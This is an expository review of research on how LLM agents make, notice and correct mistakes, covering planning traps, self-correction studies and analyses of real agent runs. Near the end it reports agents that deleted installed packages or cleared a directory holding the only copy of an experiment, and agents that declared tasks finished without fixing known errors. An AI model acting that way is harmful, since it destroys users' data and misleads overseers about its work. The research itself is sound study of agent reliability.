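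The agent sometimes recovered after getting stuck. A fault in the harness once left it unable to move on a road. It tried various ways out for four hours, then thought of using a flying Pokémon to leave.

### Choosing a path too early

An agent can also commit too soon because it does not look far enough ahead. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, studied this in a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which the agent answers a question by moving from one item to the next. The graph always contained a path to the answer. Using Llama 3.1 8B, they compared three ways of choosing a move:

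- take the move that looks best now;
- keep several promising paths open, but rank them by how good each move looked when the agent made it;
- simulate what would follow from each move before choosing.

As the required path got longer, accuracy fell quickly under the first two methods and more slowly when the agent looked ahead. Under the first two, the agent often fell into traps, which are moves that look best immediately but lead to a poor part of the graph. If a move that leads to a dead end scores 0.9 and one that leads to the answer scores 0.6, an agent that ranks moves only by these scores will take the first, however well it judges each move.

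A further experiment forced the first move. All three methods did about equally well when that move was correct, and all failed when it was a trap. The first move therefore mattered a great deal, but the trap may have been hard to escape whatever the agent did next, since even the agent that looked ahead failed.

This experiment tests how the agent chooses a path more than how it responds to contradiction, since the agent never states an assumption that an observation then refutes. In the shop example, looking further ahead would not reveal that the times are in UTC, because the agent would simulate each future with the same wrong assumption. In both the experiment and the shop example, an early choice limits what later steps can achieve.

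Wang, Wu and colleagues propose that an agent should simulate several futures, carry out only the next action, and then plan again. This approach suits their graph, where the agent can work out the result of every move in advance, but it is less clearly suitable when planning is slow or observations are unreliable.

### When to keep the plan

An agent that drops its plan at the first contrary observation will sometimes drop a good one. Suppose the agent in the shop example is 90% sure that the times are Berlin times, and that the tests are unreliable. They fail 20% of the time if the assumption is right and 80% of the time if it is wrong. One failure changes the odds in favour of the assumption from 9 to 1 to

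9 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 2.25 to 1.

The assumption is still more likely right than wrong. A second, independent failure lowers the odds to about 0.56 to 1, so the agent should then favour UTC. Keeping the plan would therefore be reasonable here after one failure but not after several. If the test always gives the same result for the same code, though, running it again adds no evidence, and the agent should take the first failure seriously. The agent can also check which time zone the file uses before it decides, which might take only one turn.

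Reconsidering a plan also takes time. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff tested how often an agent should do it. Their simulated agents moved around a grid and earned points at holes that appeared and disappeared. A bold agent finished its current plan before making a new one, while a cautious agent reconsidered after every step. Bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, because cautious ones spent time on reviews that rarely changed their plans. When the grid changed quickly, bold agents kept heading for holes that had disappeared, and cautious agents did better.

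A simple model shows why. Suppose a review of the plan takes as long as c actions, the agent reviews its plan every k actions, and the plan has a small chance q of becoming useless at each action. When that happens, the agent wastes about k/2 actions before its next review. The cost per action is then roughly

c/k + qk/2,

which is smallest when k = √(2c/q). If a review takes as long as two actions and the plan has a 1% chance of becoming useless at each action, the agent should review it about every 20 actions. With a 4% chance, it should do so about every 10. An agent that reviewed its plan after every action would spend two thirds of its time on reviews.

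Plan thrashing is the opposite of plan anchoring: the agent switches plans so often that it finishes none of them. In the shop example, it might start converting the times, see an unrelated test fail, go back to the grouping function, and then return to the conversion when the original test fails again. Each switch leaves unfinished edits in the code and another abandoned plan in the context.

The calculation assumes that the agent reviews its plan on a fixed schedule, but the agent could instead review it only when a result differs from what the plan predicted. This takes little effort while the work is going well, and it gives the agent a reason to stop when it isn't. The plan then has to include predictions, such as "after this edit, the test for the order at 23:30 will pass".

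## What models can correct without outside help

An agent often has no test to run and can only reread its own work. Unaided self-correction means finding and repairing one's own error without a test, tool, person or other outside signal.

A model can't correct every error by rereading its context. It can catch a wrong sum, because the context holds the numbers and the model knows how to add. But in the shop example, nothing in the agent's context contradicts its assumption that the order times are in Berlin time until it runs its tests. Rereading can at most make the agent doubtful enough to inspect the file, and the correction would then depend on a new observation.

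### Four parts of a correction

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reproduces an exchange with GPT-3.5 about a birthday party. Christina invites 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of them won't come. At $2 per bag, she needs 12 bags for $24. The model calculated that 12 friends would come, then multiplied by 0.75 again and got 9 bags for $18.

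The researchers then prompted the model to review its answer and find problems with it. The model reached the correct cost of $24 but misidentified its mistake. It had allowed for the absent guests twice, but its review gave the error as the figure of 0.75 bags per invited guest, which came from the problem and was right.

A full correction has four parts, and this one went wrong in the middle:

1. Detecting the error means judging that something is wrong. The model did this, though the prompt had told it to look for problems.
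2. Locating it means picking out the faulty step. The model blamed the wrong one.
3. Repairing it means putting something correct in its place. The model got the right cost.
4. Stating it openly means telling the reader which earlier claim was wrong. The model made such a statement, but the statement was false.

A model can also fix an error without detecting it, by solving the problem again from the beginning. And it can report an error that doesn't exist. In another exchange, GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. When it was then given the same prompt, it said the calculation contained a mistake.

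An agent's wrong claim stays in its history, so openly saying that the claim was wrong may matter as much as correcting it. If the model silently arrives at the right answer, it will read both versions in later turns with no indication of which is correct. Cheng and colleagues' results with labels on wrong drafts suggest that such a statement would help some models, but not all.

### Revision against the answer key

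By 2023, several papers had reported that models improved their answers by criticising them. Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure without outside feedback. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again with the review in its context, for up to two revisions. They also ran a version that used the answer key to decide when to stop. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge).

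| Model and questions | First answer | One revision | Two revisions | Revision with the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| Llama-2-70B, mathematics | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | not tested |
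| Llama-2-70B, everyday knowledge | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | not tested |

Without the answer key, accuracy fell in every row, by an amount that depended on the model and the wording of the request. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 91.5% to between 90% and 91% after two revisions, depending on which of three prompts it received. That is a loss of one to three correct answers out of 200, which could be chance. The losses for Llama-2, and for GPT-3.5 on everyday knowledge, are far too large to be chance.

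The models often failed to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer to a mathematics problem, it was more likely to spoil a right one than to fix a wrong one. This lowers accuracy more for better models, because they have more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix. GPT-4 got 95.5% of the mathematics problems right at first. If revision spoils 1% of those answers, it has to fix more than 21% of the wrong ones to raise accuracy. If it spoils 5%, accuracy falls even if it fixes every wrong answer.

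The answer key removes this problem, because the procedure stops as soon as the answer is right. Huang and colleagues found that two of the earlier successes, including a well-known method called Reflexion, depended on such a key. Even guessing would look like self-correction under this rule. On CommonSenseQA, where each question has five options, a program could replace GPT-3.5's wrong answers at random, never trying the same option twice and stopping when an answer matched the key. Two attempts would fix half of the wrong answers and raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached by reviewing its work with the key.

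Other gains disappeared when the comparison allowed the same number of responses. In one method, several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. Three copies of GPT-3.5 with two rounds of debate, which produced nine responses in all, reached 83.0% accuracy on GSM8K. Taking the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. Voting improves accuracy without an outside signal, but it doesn't involve correction, because the model generates each answer without the earlier ones in its context.

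Self-Refine, another method, owed part of its success to a poor initial prompt. One of its tasks was to write sentences using all of 20 to 30 given concepts, but the requirement to include every concept was clear only in the feedback prompt. In a rerun, self-correction raised the share of concepts covered from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement into the initial prompt, the model covered 81.8% before self-correction and 75.1% after it.

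These results concern reasoning in models that are now old. The paper acknowledges that models had improved the style or safety of their answers by revising them. It suggests this worked because a model can often judge whether a reply is inappropriate, even when it can't judge whether its own reasoning is sound.

### Finding the wrong step

Models that cannot judge their reasoning might have trouble finding mistakes or fixing them. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the two separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*. Several of the leading models of the time generally struggled to find logical mistakes in reasoning they were given, even when the mistakes were objective and unambiguous. When the researchers told models where the mistake was and let them go back to that point, performance improved on all five reasoning tasks.

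The models' weakness was therefore in finding errors. But giving a model the location of a mistake also reveals that a mistake exists and that the rest needs no rework, so the gain measures repair with outside help. Tyen and colleagues also report that one can find the location without the correct answers or training data from the same kind of task, so the help need not come from someone who has already solved the problem.

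Knowing the right answer does not seem to be enough for a model to locate an error. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) tested whether models could find the first wrong step in a student's solution when also given a correct reference solution. A model can detect the error by comparing the two final answers, so it only has to locate it. According to the study's full title, models fail "even when allowed to peek into the solution".

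Kamoi and colleagues (2024) surveyed this work in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and described when self-correction succeeds. *The Self-Correction Illusion* reviews the same literature and concludes that when correction worked, the signal typically came from outside the model, such as from a tool or from running the program.

### The same error in two places

A model may also fail to correct its own error even when it is able to recognise it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by putting identical errors in two places. In one condition, the error is in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continues. In the other, the same text is in the user's message, and the model writes a new reply.

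The benchmark has three parts:

- 286 trivial questions with a wrong answer attached, such as 1 + 1 = 3;
- 1,313 school mathematics solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake;
- 448 solutions to harder problems in which a language model had made a genuine mistake.

Tsui counts an error as corrected if the model arrives at the right final answer, and defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

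Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%. This means that when an error is in their own output, models lose on average nearly two thirds of the accuracy they show when the same error comes from the user, not that they miss 64.5% of their errors. The table gives four individual results as percent accuracy. The last row comes from an additional test outside mathematics.

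| Model and task | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, trivial questions | 99.7 | 42.7 | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, school mathematics | 97.4 | 65.5 | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, harder mathematics | 38.2 | 8.0 | 79% |
| Qwen3-14B, tracking shuffled objects | 99.6 | 9.6 | 90% |

Because the blind spot is a ratio, a weak model can have a large one without a large gap. Haiku's blind spot is bigger than Sonnet's, even though Haiku loses 30 points on the harder problems and Sonnet loses 57 on the trivial ones. The Qwen result is hard to dismiss, because that model could solve nearly every puzzle but usually didn't when the error was in its own reply.

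The two conditions differ in more than who made the mistake. A reply is normally finished after a sentence such as "The answer is 3", and in the paper's example the model stops there. It may never have checked whether the answer was right. A user's message always calls for a reply, and a user who states an answer practically invites comment on it. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the speaker from that of the position in the conversation, and limits the claim to what he calls conversational role. Most of an agent's past errors are also in earlier, completed messages, which neither condition tests.

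The planted errors probably exaggerate how much models could correct. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models as if the user had made them. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of these errors. They had the knowledge to catch that share the first time but did not use it. For the rest, the models may have lacked the knowledge, or they may have failed to use it regardless of who appeared to have made the error.

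Tsui points to training data as the cause. He counted words such as "wait" and "however" in eight collections of training examples. A typical example from ordinary conversational data had none, while two large collections produced by reasoning models had medians of 30 and 170 per example. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples produced by reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76%. Almost none of these examples were about mathematics, so the model had probably not just learned to solve the test problems.

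He also found a cause inside two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. He measured the average difference between each model's internal states in the two conditions, then shifted the state towards the "user" side while the model was processing an error in its own reply. This shift made the models correct more errors, while an equally large shift in a random direction usually did not. This is good evidence that whether these models correct an error depends on where it appears, and not only on what they know.

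### What the word "Wait" adds

Tsui also had a much simpler remedy. He added "Wait" after the wrong text in the model's reply and let the model continue, which reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-32B rose from 4.5% to 79.3% correct answers, averaged over the three parts of the benchmark, and DeepSeek-V3 rose from 56.7% to 90.2%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

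The models were clearly able to correct these errors, but it is less clear that they could do so unaided. Every answer in the benchmark is wrong, so the experimenter adds "Wait" only where there is an error to find. A model that changed its answer whenever it saw "Wait" would score very well here but do badly in normal use, where most answers may be right. Judging whether "Wait" helps overall also requires knowing how often it makes a model abandon a correct answer, which can't be measured on wrong answers alone.

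Part of the benefit of adding "Wait" may come from making the model write more, because a reply that would have ended at "The answer is 3" has to continue. This fits Tsui's finding that adding the word hardly moved the models' internal states towards the "user" side. The word must therefore work mostly in a different way from the shift he applied.

### Changing the label on a wrong claim

*The Self-Correction Illusion*, published in June 2026, tests a situation closer to an agent's. The researchers inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into an agent's record as one of its own thoughts. They let the agent continue for two turns and kept the cases where it did not correct the claim. Then they told the agent to audit its reasoning, explicitly identify any intermediate result that looked wrong, and correct it before giving the final answer.

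In the baseline, the agent received only this instruction. In the other conditions, it first received another copy of the false claim, as a user's message, calculator output or an entry in a system message tagged "memory". The claim was worded identically throughout. A second language model judged whether the agent explicitly named the claim and rejected it.

In 10 of the study's 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of the new labels significantly raised the rate of explicit correction, with the best label adding 23 to 93 percentage points. Nine remain significant after a stricter adjustment for the number of comparisons. In logic puzzles, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the false claim in the baseline, but rejected it in 93.3% of cases when a user's message repeated it. Claude Sonnet 4's rate in mathematics rose from 53.3% to 93.3%.

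Each combination was tested on 30 cases, so one case changes the result by 3.3 points. Thirty cases are enough to establish effects of this size, but not to measure them precisely. The results also depend a good deal on the wording of the audit. For Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics, the memory label added 53.3 points with the main experiment's wording, the largest gain among the five wordings tested. With the other four, it added 6.7, 26.7, 30.0 and 40.0 points. The average over all five is about 31 points.

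The baseline also lacks the extra copy of the claim. An agent that has written a dozen statements and is shown one of them again just before an audit can guess which one to check. The copy would then tell it where the error is, which Tyen and colleagues found models need to know. The researchers addressed this objection with a series of controls, all on Qwen2.5-72B in mathematics. The table shows them alongside the main conditions.

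| Extra copy of the false claim | Explicitly rejected (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7 |
| Repeated as the agent's own thought | 23.3 |
| In square brackets | 33.3 |
| After the word "NOTE" | 36.7 |
| Between plain tags, with no role | 40.0 |
| As a user's message | 43.3 |
| As a calculator's output | 43.3 |
| In a system message, under a nonsense tag | 30.0 |
| In a system message, tagged "memory" | 70.0 |

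Repeating the claim as a thought had little effect, so neither the repetition nor its late position explains the gain. Separating the repeated claim from the agent's thoughts helped more. But the labels "user" and "calculator" added only one case in 30 over plain tags, and the system role with a nonsense tag did no better than plain tags. Only tags with a meaning did clearly better, ranging from 50% for "note" to 70% for "memory". The paper attributes 30 of the 53 points to the role label, but that step changed both the role and the word, and the paper's appendix attributes the decisive share to the word.

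For this model and task, the controls rule out mere repetition as the explanation, but a separate message may still help by showing the agent what to check. The paper gives a similar explanation, that the agent lacks a way to treat one of its thoughts as a distinct object it can name and reject, and that the new label provides this. The other 11 combinations, including the one with the 93-point gain, have no such controls.

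As with "Wait", the researchers tested only false claims. They chose which claim to repeat because they knew it was wrong, and they did not measure how often an agent would reject a correct claim under the same labels. They acknowledge both limits and describe the method as the second half of a system that would first have to find the suspicious claims.

The agents also did not get more answers right. In a separate check of the final answers, the researchers found the following.

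| Model and condition | Explicitly rejected the claim (%) | Correct final answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, audit only | 16.7 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, memory label | 70.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, audit only | 0.0 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, calculator label | 3.3 | 86.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, memory label | 86.7 | 56.7 |

None of the differences in final answers is statistically significant. In the baseline, most agents worked out the right result without mentioning the false claim. Relabelling therefore mainly changed the last of the four parts of a correction, openly stating the error. The experiment doesn't show whether the silent agents noticed the error or simply redid the sum. Telling agents to distrust themselves did not make them more open. Qwen2.5-72B never explicitly rejected the claim when reminded that intermediate arithmetic may be wrong.

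Another test in the same paper did measure final answers. The researchers took mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly and inserted a false claim. When the claim appeared among the agent's own thoughts, the agent adopted it in its final answer 83.3% of the time. When the claim came from a user, a tool or memory, the rate was at most 3.3%, no higher than when no claim was inserted. Adding one sentence that told the agent to treat the memory as true and not to verify it raised the rate for claims from memory to 70%. This suggests that an instruction can quite easily stop a model from checking outside claims.

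### Recounting at every turn

Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task is a fair test of whether models can correct their own mistakes without help. The context contains every word and every value, so the model could find any past mistake by redoing the sum, and nobody tells it whether it has made one. The researchers prompted models to check their previous total at each turn and, if necessary, recalculate the whole sum before adding the new value.

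Gemma3 models, which wrote out their reasoning step by step, became more accurate in the early turns. But the checks made every reply longer, so the models ran out of context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed more sharply than it had without the checks. Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved. They often failed at the check itself, sometimes by making new arithmetic errors when they recalculated. The checks also had less to correct, because a faulty history had not lowered these models' accuracy.

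A full recount at turn t adds up t values, so recounting at every one of 100 turns takes 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 additions instead of 100. If each addition comes with a few words of explanation, the checks soon take up far more space than the work.

A recount is also no more reliable than the total it is supposed to check. Suppose a model gets each addition right 99.9% of the time. A total carried through 100 turns without checking is right about 90% of the time, and so is a recount of the same 100 values. If the two disagree, the model has detected an error but needs a third count to decide between them. Gemma3's early gains are consistent with this, because a recount of five values is short and seldom wrong. They are among the few gains in this research that involve no outside signal.

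### Repair after a confirmed failure

Agents do better when something outside them determines whether they have failed. In Self-Direction, the method described in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues, 2026), an agent that fails a task reviews its record of the attempt, works out a lesson and writes up to 24 short training examples from it. The system uses these to train an adapter, a small set of additional weights that leaves the original model unchanged, and the agent tries again with the adapter loaded. If it fails again, it gets a last attempt without the adapter.

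With Qwen3.6-27B, the success rate rose from 38.8% to 55.8% on GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks for assistants. It rose from 51.7% to 65.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and from 64.4% to 73.3% on Claw-Eval, which tests the use of tools such as email and calendars.

The repair starts only after a verified failure, although the name suggests unaided correction. Verification means comparing the agent's answer with a reference answer on GAIA and running hidden tests on Terminal-Bench. The agent therefore never spoils a result that was already right, the same advantage the answer key gave GPT-3.5. Kansal and colleagues themselves describe the method as a way to use feedback from the environment or a user.

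Unlike the earlier studies, this one includes a baseline with the same advantage. The baseline agent gets three independent attempts at each GAIA task, and any success counts. It gains 10.9 points, while Self-Direction gains 17.0. Repeated attempts alone would therefore account for about 18 of the 28 tasks that Self-Direction rescued, and the lessons for about 10. The content of a lesson also matters, because an adapter trained for a different kind of task made the model perform worse than the original.

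So the agent depended on others to detect the failure, but it located and repaired the mistake itself, without a stronger model as a teacher. It still failed 73 of the 101 GAIA tasks that it had failed at first. Some lessons carried over to new tasks. Lessons from easier GAIA tasks raised success on harder ones by 10.5 points, and three adapters from one group of Claw-Eval tasks raised success in another group from 75.0% to 87.5% without further training. These gains may also depend on outside verdicts, since the system is designed to retrieve a stored adapter once it has detected a mistake.

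## What follows the first mistake in real agent runs

Researchers who inject errors choose what goes wrong and where. In real runs, agents make their own mistakes on tasks that range from easy to nearly impossible, and a mistake can damage files as well as add text to the history. Records of these runs show how often one error follows another and how often agents still finish the task, but they are much weaker evidence of why either happens.

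*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyses 2,518 runs. Of these, 1,851 are attempts at command-line tasks from TerminalBench, which the paper classes as computer use. Another 565 are attempts to repair real software from several versions of SWE-bench, and 102 are analyses of biological data from BixBench. The software and command-line runs come from five models released in 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They average about 30 steps, and the longest has 200.

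### What counted as a mistake

Human annotators judged each step of the software and command-line runs. They marked a step as wrong if it met three conditions:

- It committed the agent to something, such as an edit or a conclusion, and did not merely read a file.
- It was wrong given what the agent knew at the time.
- It led away from any path that could still solve the task.

Two annotators independently looked for the first mistake, meaning the earliest wrong step, and a third settled disagreements. The two annotators' agreement was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step was the first mistake, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The step-to-step figures below leave out the BixBench runs because the annotators marked only the first mistake in those runs.

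Despite the third condition, a later step can offset a mistake. Rahman and colleagues count an agent as recovered if it solves the task after making a first mistake, so an agent that repairs that mistake but then fails for another reason has not recovered.

The table sorts all the runs. The paper gives the two exact numbers, and the other two follow from its totals.

| | First mistake found | No single mistake found |
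|---|---|---|
| Task solved | 343 | about 810 |
| Task failed | about 780 | 588 |

Agents failed to recover in 69.5% of the runs with a first mistake. But runs without one also failed about 42% of the time. According to the paper, the failure in those 588 runs built up gradually and had no turning point.

A first mistake mattered much less in software tasks than in computer use. In the software runs, agents solved 72% of the tasks in which they made a mistake and roughly three quarters of those in which they didn't (the second figure is calculated from the paper's percentages). In computer use, agents solved 19% of tasks after a mistake and about half without one.

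### Noticing the mistake

Rahman and colleagues had a language model read each agent's reasoning after its first mistake to see whether the agent noticed it. In 38.5% of runs, the agent never acknowledged the mistake. Agents that did acknowledge it were usually reacting to an error message. With nothing visibly broken, agents caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. In 72.6% of runs, the agent kept working or declared the task finished without correcting the mistake.

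The paper calls the combination of not recovering, not noticing and carrying on a "failure signature". All three occurred together in only 13.7% of runs, compared with about 19% expected if they were unrelated, so they do not tend to go together. This is probably because agents fail in opposite ways in software engineering and computer use.

In software engineering, agents overlooked 76% of their mistakes but still solved 72% of the tasks. In computer use, they usually noticed the mistake but rarely solved the task. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A failing test or an error trace exposes a coding mistake that the agent's reasoning missed, and a passing test confirms the repair. The command-line tasks offer less such feedback.

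Failing tests plausibly led to most of the repairs, but nobody removed the tests to see whether recovery would fall. This explanation also fits poorly with how the paper measures noticing. An agent that acknowledges a mistake after an error message counts as having noticed it. If failing tests led to most of the repairs, one would expect the agents to mention the failures, and those runs would not be among the 76% counted as not noticing. Some of the coding mistakes may have done little harm, which would also explain why they affected the outcome so little.

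Within each domain, agents that noticed a mistake recovered about as often as agents that did not. Coding agents recovered in 76% of runs either way, though this comparison presumably covers only some of the runs, since the overall figure is 72%. In computer use, agents recovered in 18% of runs when they noticed the mistake and 16% when they did not. Noticing may still help, because agents may notice mainly the mistakes that cause the most trouble.

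Pooling the domains gives a very different result. The paper's percentages imply that agents recovered in roughly 23% of runs in which they noticed the mistake and 44% of those in which they did not. Noticing looks harmful in the pooled data only because it happens mostly in computer use, where recovery is rare whether or not the agent notices the mistake.

Models also struggle to find the mistake even when they can read the complete run afterwards. The best of six large models identified the exact step in 26.8% of failed software runs, and the best result in computer use was 32.3%. Rahman and colleagues call their findings on recovery and noticing "directional" because the samples are small, and they list further analyses of recovery as pending.

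### One wrong step after another

The human labels also show how often one wrong step directly follows another.

| Domain | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% | 13.7 |
| Computer use | 5.3% | 58.1% | 10.9 |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that a wrong step makes the next one 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. Even so, the next step is often correct. These rates imply that an unbroken series of wrong steps lasts 1.7 steps on average in software engineering and 2.4 in computer use. About 84% of the failed runs ended on a step that the annotators had marked as correct. The agent therefore typically goes back to taking steps that are reasonable in themselves but leaves the earlier mistake in place, much as the model in Serval's experiment kept adding 1 to a wrong count.

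The harm from a mistake may also appear several steps later. In part of Wang and colleagues' collection of failed multi-agent runs, visible symptoms appeared a median of 5 steps after a fabricated fact and 8.5 steps after a misread observation, though the second figure comes from only 10 cases.

Rahman and colleagues also had a language model sort the mistakes into new ones and consequences of earlier ones. New mistakes made up 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third. Reasoning and planning mistakes accounted for 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes. Faulty actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, accounted for 24% of first mistakes but 45% of all mistakes. This is consistent with an agent forming a false belief and then issuing commands that fail because of it.

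But a judge who reads a finished run can easily mistake a series of separate errors for a causal chain. A second model agreed only moderately with the first on which mistakes were fresh. In 26 of their 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues also found a second fault that was independent of the first and contributed to the failure too.

### Easy and hard runs in one average

The jump in the error rate would appear even if no error caused another. Suppose that 90% of steps come from easy runs, where the agent gets 1% of steps wrong, and 10% come from hard runs, where it gets 50% wrong. Within each run, the error rate is constant and earlier mistakes have no effect. The table shows 10,000 steps.

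| Current step | In easy runs | In hard runs | Followed by a wrong step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8,910 | 500 | 89.1 + 250 = 339.1 of 9,410 | 3.6% |
| Wrong | 90 | 500 | 0.9 + 250 = 250.9 of 590 | 42.5% |

In this example, the next step is almost 12 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one, about the same ratio as in the real runs. A wrong step has no influence on the next, but it is a sign that the run is hard. Of the 590 wrong steps, 85% are in hard runs, compared with 5% of the correct ones. Zhao's objection to inferring a falling risk of failure from METR's results is based on the same kind of mixture.

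The real data mix different kinds of runs. Of the 2,416 software and command-line runs that the paper breaks down, 1,328 have no wrong step. These runs add thousands of correct steps that follow correct steps, but no steps that follow a wrong one. If their lengths match the averages in the released benchmark, leaving them out would raise the error rate after a correct step to roughly 8% in software engineering and 13% in computer use, and the ratios would fall to about 5. This calculation probably overcorrects, because it keeps only runs known to contain an error, and the first error in a run nearly always follows a correct step. It still shows that the published ratios depend strongly on which runs are included in the average.

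Within failed runs, the number of mistakes rose from the first third to the last. A mixture of runs with different but constant error rates can't explain this rise, because constant rates would spread mistakes evenly within each run. Self-conditioning could explain it, but so could tasks getting harder towards the end.

The labels may also make errors cluster. Reading a file never counts as a mistake, so a long stretch of reading produces a long series of correct steps. Only decisions and changes can count as mistakes, and a wrong step often comes among other changes, which can also be wrong.

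One of the two collections that supplied the software and command-line runs has a further problem. In *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) labelled failed runs by working backwards from the failing test, asking at each point which earlier decision had led to the error. This method finds wrong steps that belong to a chain and may miss an isolated slip unrelated to the failure. For their benchmark, Li and colleagues also picked long runs with "clear failure cascades". Rahman and colleagues checked and standardised the labels, but that would not undo the selection of runs.

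Comparing several runs of the same task would remove some of these problems. The *CodeTracer* collection includes attempts at each task by different models and harnesses, so researchers could test whether an early mistake predicts later ones for the same task and model. Rahman and colleagues report the step-to-step rates only by domain.

A similar doubt applies to another result in *CodeTracer*, that giving agents more steps helped up to about 40 and very little after that. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 38.0% of tasks within 40 steps and 41.7% within 100, while GPT-5 stayed at 47.1%. Li and colleagues suggest that agents which commit early to a wrong hypothesis spend the extra steps on repeated exploration and trial-and-error edits. That may be true of many runs, but the tasks still unsolved after 40 steps are also harder, which could explain the small gains too.

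### Damage outside the context

A mistake can also cause later mistakes independently of the history. In the shop example, the agent has already saved a faulty edit when the test fails at turn 4. A second agent that took over at that point with an empty history would inherit the faulty code and might fail for that reason alone.

Some damage is much worse. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, the agent deleted the packages installed in its environment. In another, it ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The benchmark scored both tasks as solved. A command that needed the missing packages or data would fail for any agent, regardless of its context.

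*SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark in which agents develop software through a series of milestones, shows that a single early mistake can make tests fail across dozens of later milestones. It tracks each newly broken test until the test passes again or the trial ends. Buggy code, as opposed to missing or unnecessary code, caused about 57% of the events in these chains of failures, and it often stopped later tests from running. A log that lists only test results would show a long series of failures even if the agent had made just one mistake.

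The step labels avoid part of this problem. Rahman and colleagues judge a step by what the agent knew, so a sensible command that fails because of hidden damage should not count as wrong. But damage also makes good decisions harder. Suppose that any agent, whether or not it sees the history, gets 3% of steps wrong in an intact project and 40% in a broken one. The recorded error rate would then jump about as much as it does in software engineering.

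Unlike in the mixture of easy and hard runs, the first error here does cause the later ones. It does so through the files, so restoring them would help, but deleting the error from the context would not. Separating the effect of the environment from that of the history requires an experiment that restores one and leaves the other unchanged.

### Failed runs read by hand

Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs that Zhu and colleagues had annotated in 2025 and judged whether the agents' behavior looked like self-conditioning. The runs came from GAIA, ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation) and WebShop (shopping on a simulated website).

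They searched the annotations for cases where an agent kept repeating an earlier mistake until the run failed. They also included some cases where earlier errors had led to an inefficient plan, or where the agent's own earlier outputs had led it to misjudge its progress or blame the wrong cause for a failure. They estimated that roughly 20% of the GAIA failures, 48% of the ALFWorld failures and 33% of the WebShop failures resembled self-conditioning.

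One of their ALFWorld examples closely resembles the effect in the running sum. The agent's notes left out which objects it had visited and what it had seen there, and according to the annotation, this set a precedent for all its later notes. In a WebShop example, the agent looped endlessly, rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. That could be self-conditioning, but an agent might also loop because it sticks to a bad plan or the shop's search tool returns nothing useful.

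Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their reading was subjective. They were also looking for signs of an effect they had already proposed, and they do not report a second reading by people with no stake in it. Because the sample contains only failures, the percentages do not show how often agents repeated a mistake several times and then succeeded. They also do not show how many of the failures would have happened without the earlier errors in the context.

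### Recovering from the same kind of error again

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, October 2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 runs of agents that used websites and desktop applications. Two language models annotated the errors independently, and three researchers checked every annotation. The agents recovered from 725 of the errors (52%) without outside help. The median recovery took two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks.

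Recovery here means that the agent fixed a particular error, whether or not it finished the task. In one example, an agent looking for flights types "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It recognises the error one step later and reopens the airline's site to resume the search. Even agents that fixed all their errors completed only 60.0% of their tasks. Those that fixed only some completed 18.0%, slightly less than the 20.6% for agents that fixed none.

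Duan and colleagues then looked at agents that recovered from one error and later made another. The agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of those of a different type. The researchers take this as a sign that the agent learns from the earlier recovery. If so, having a past error and its correction in the context might make the next error of that type easier to fix.

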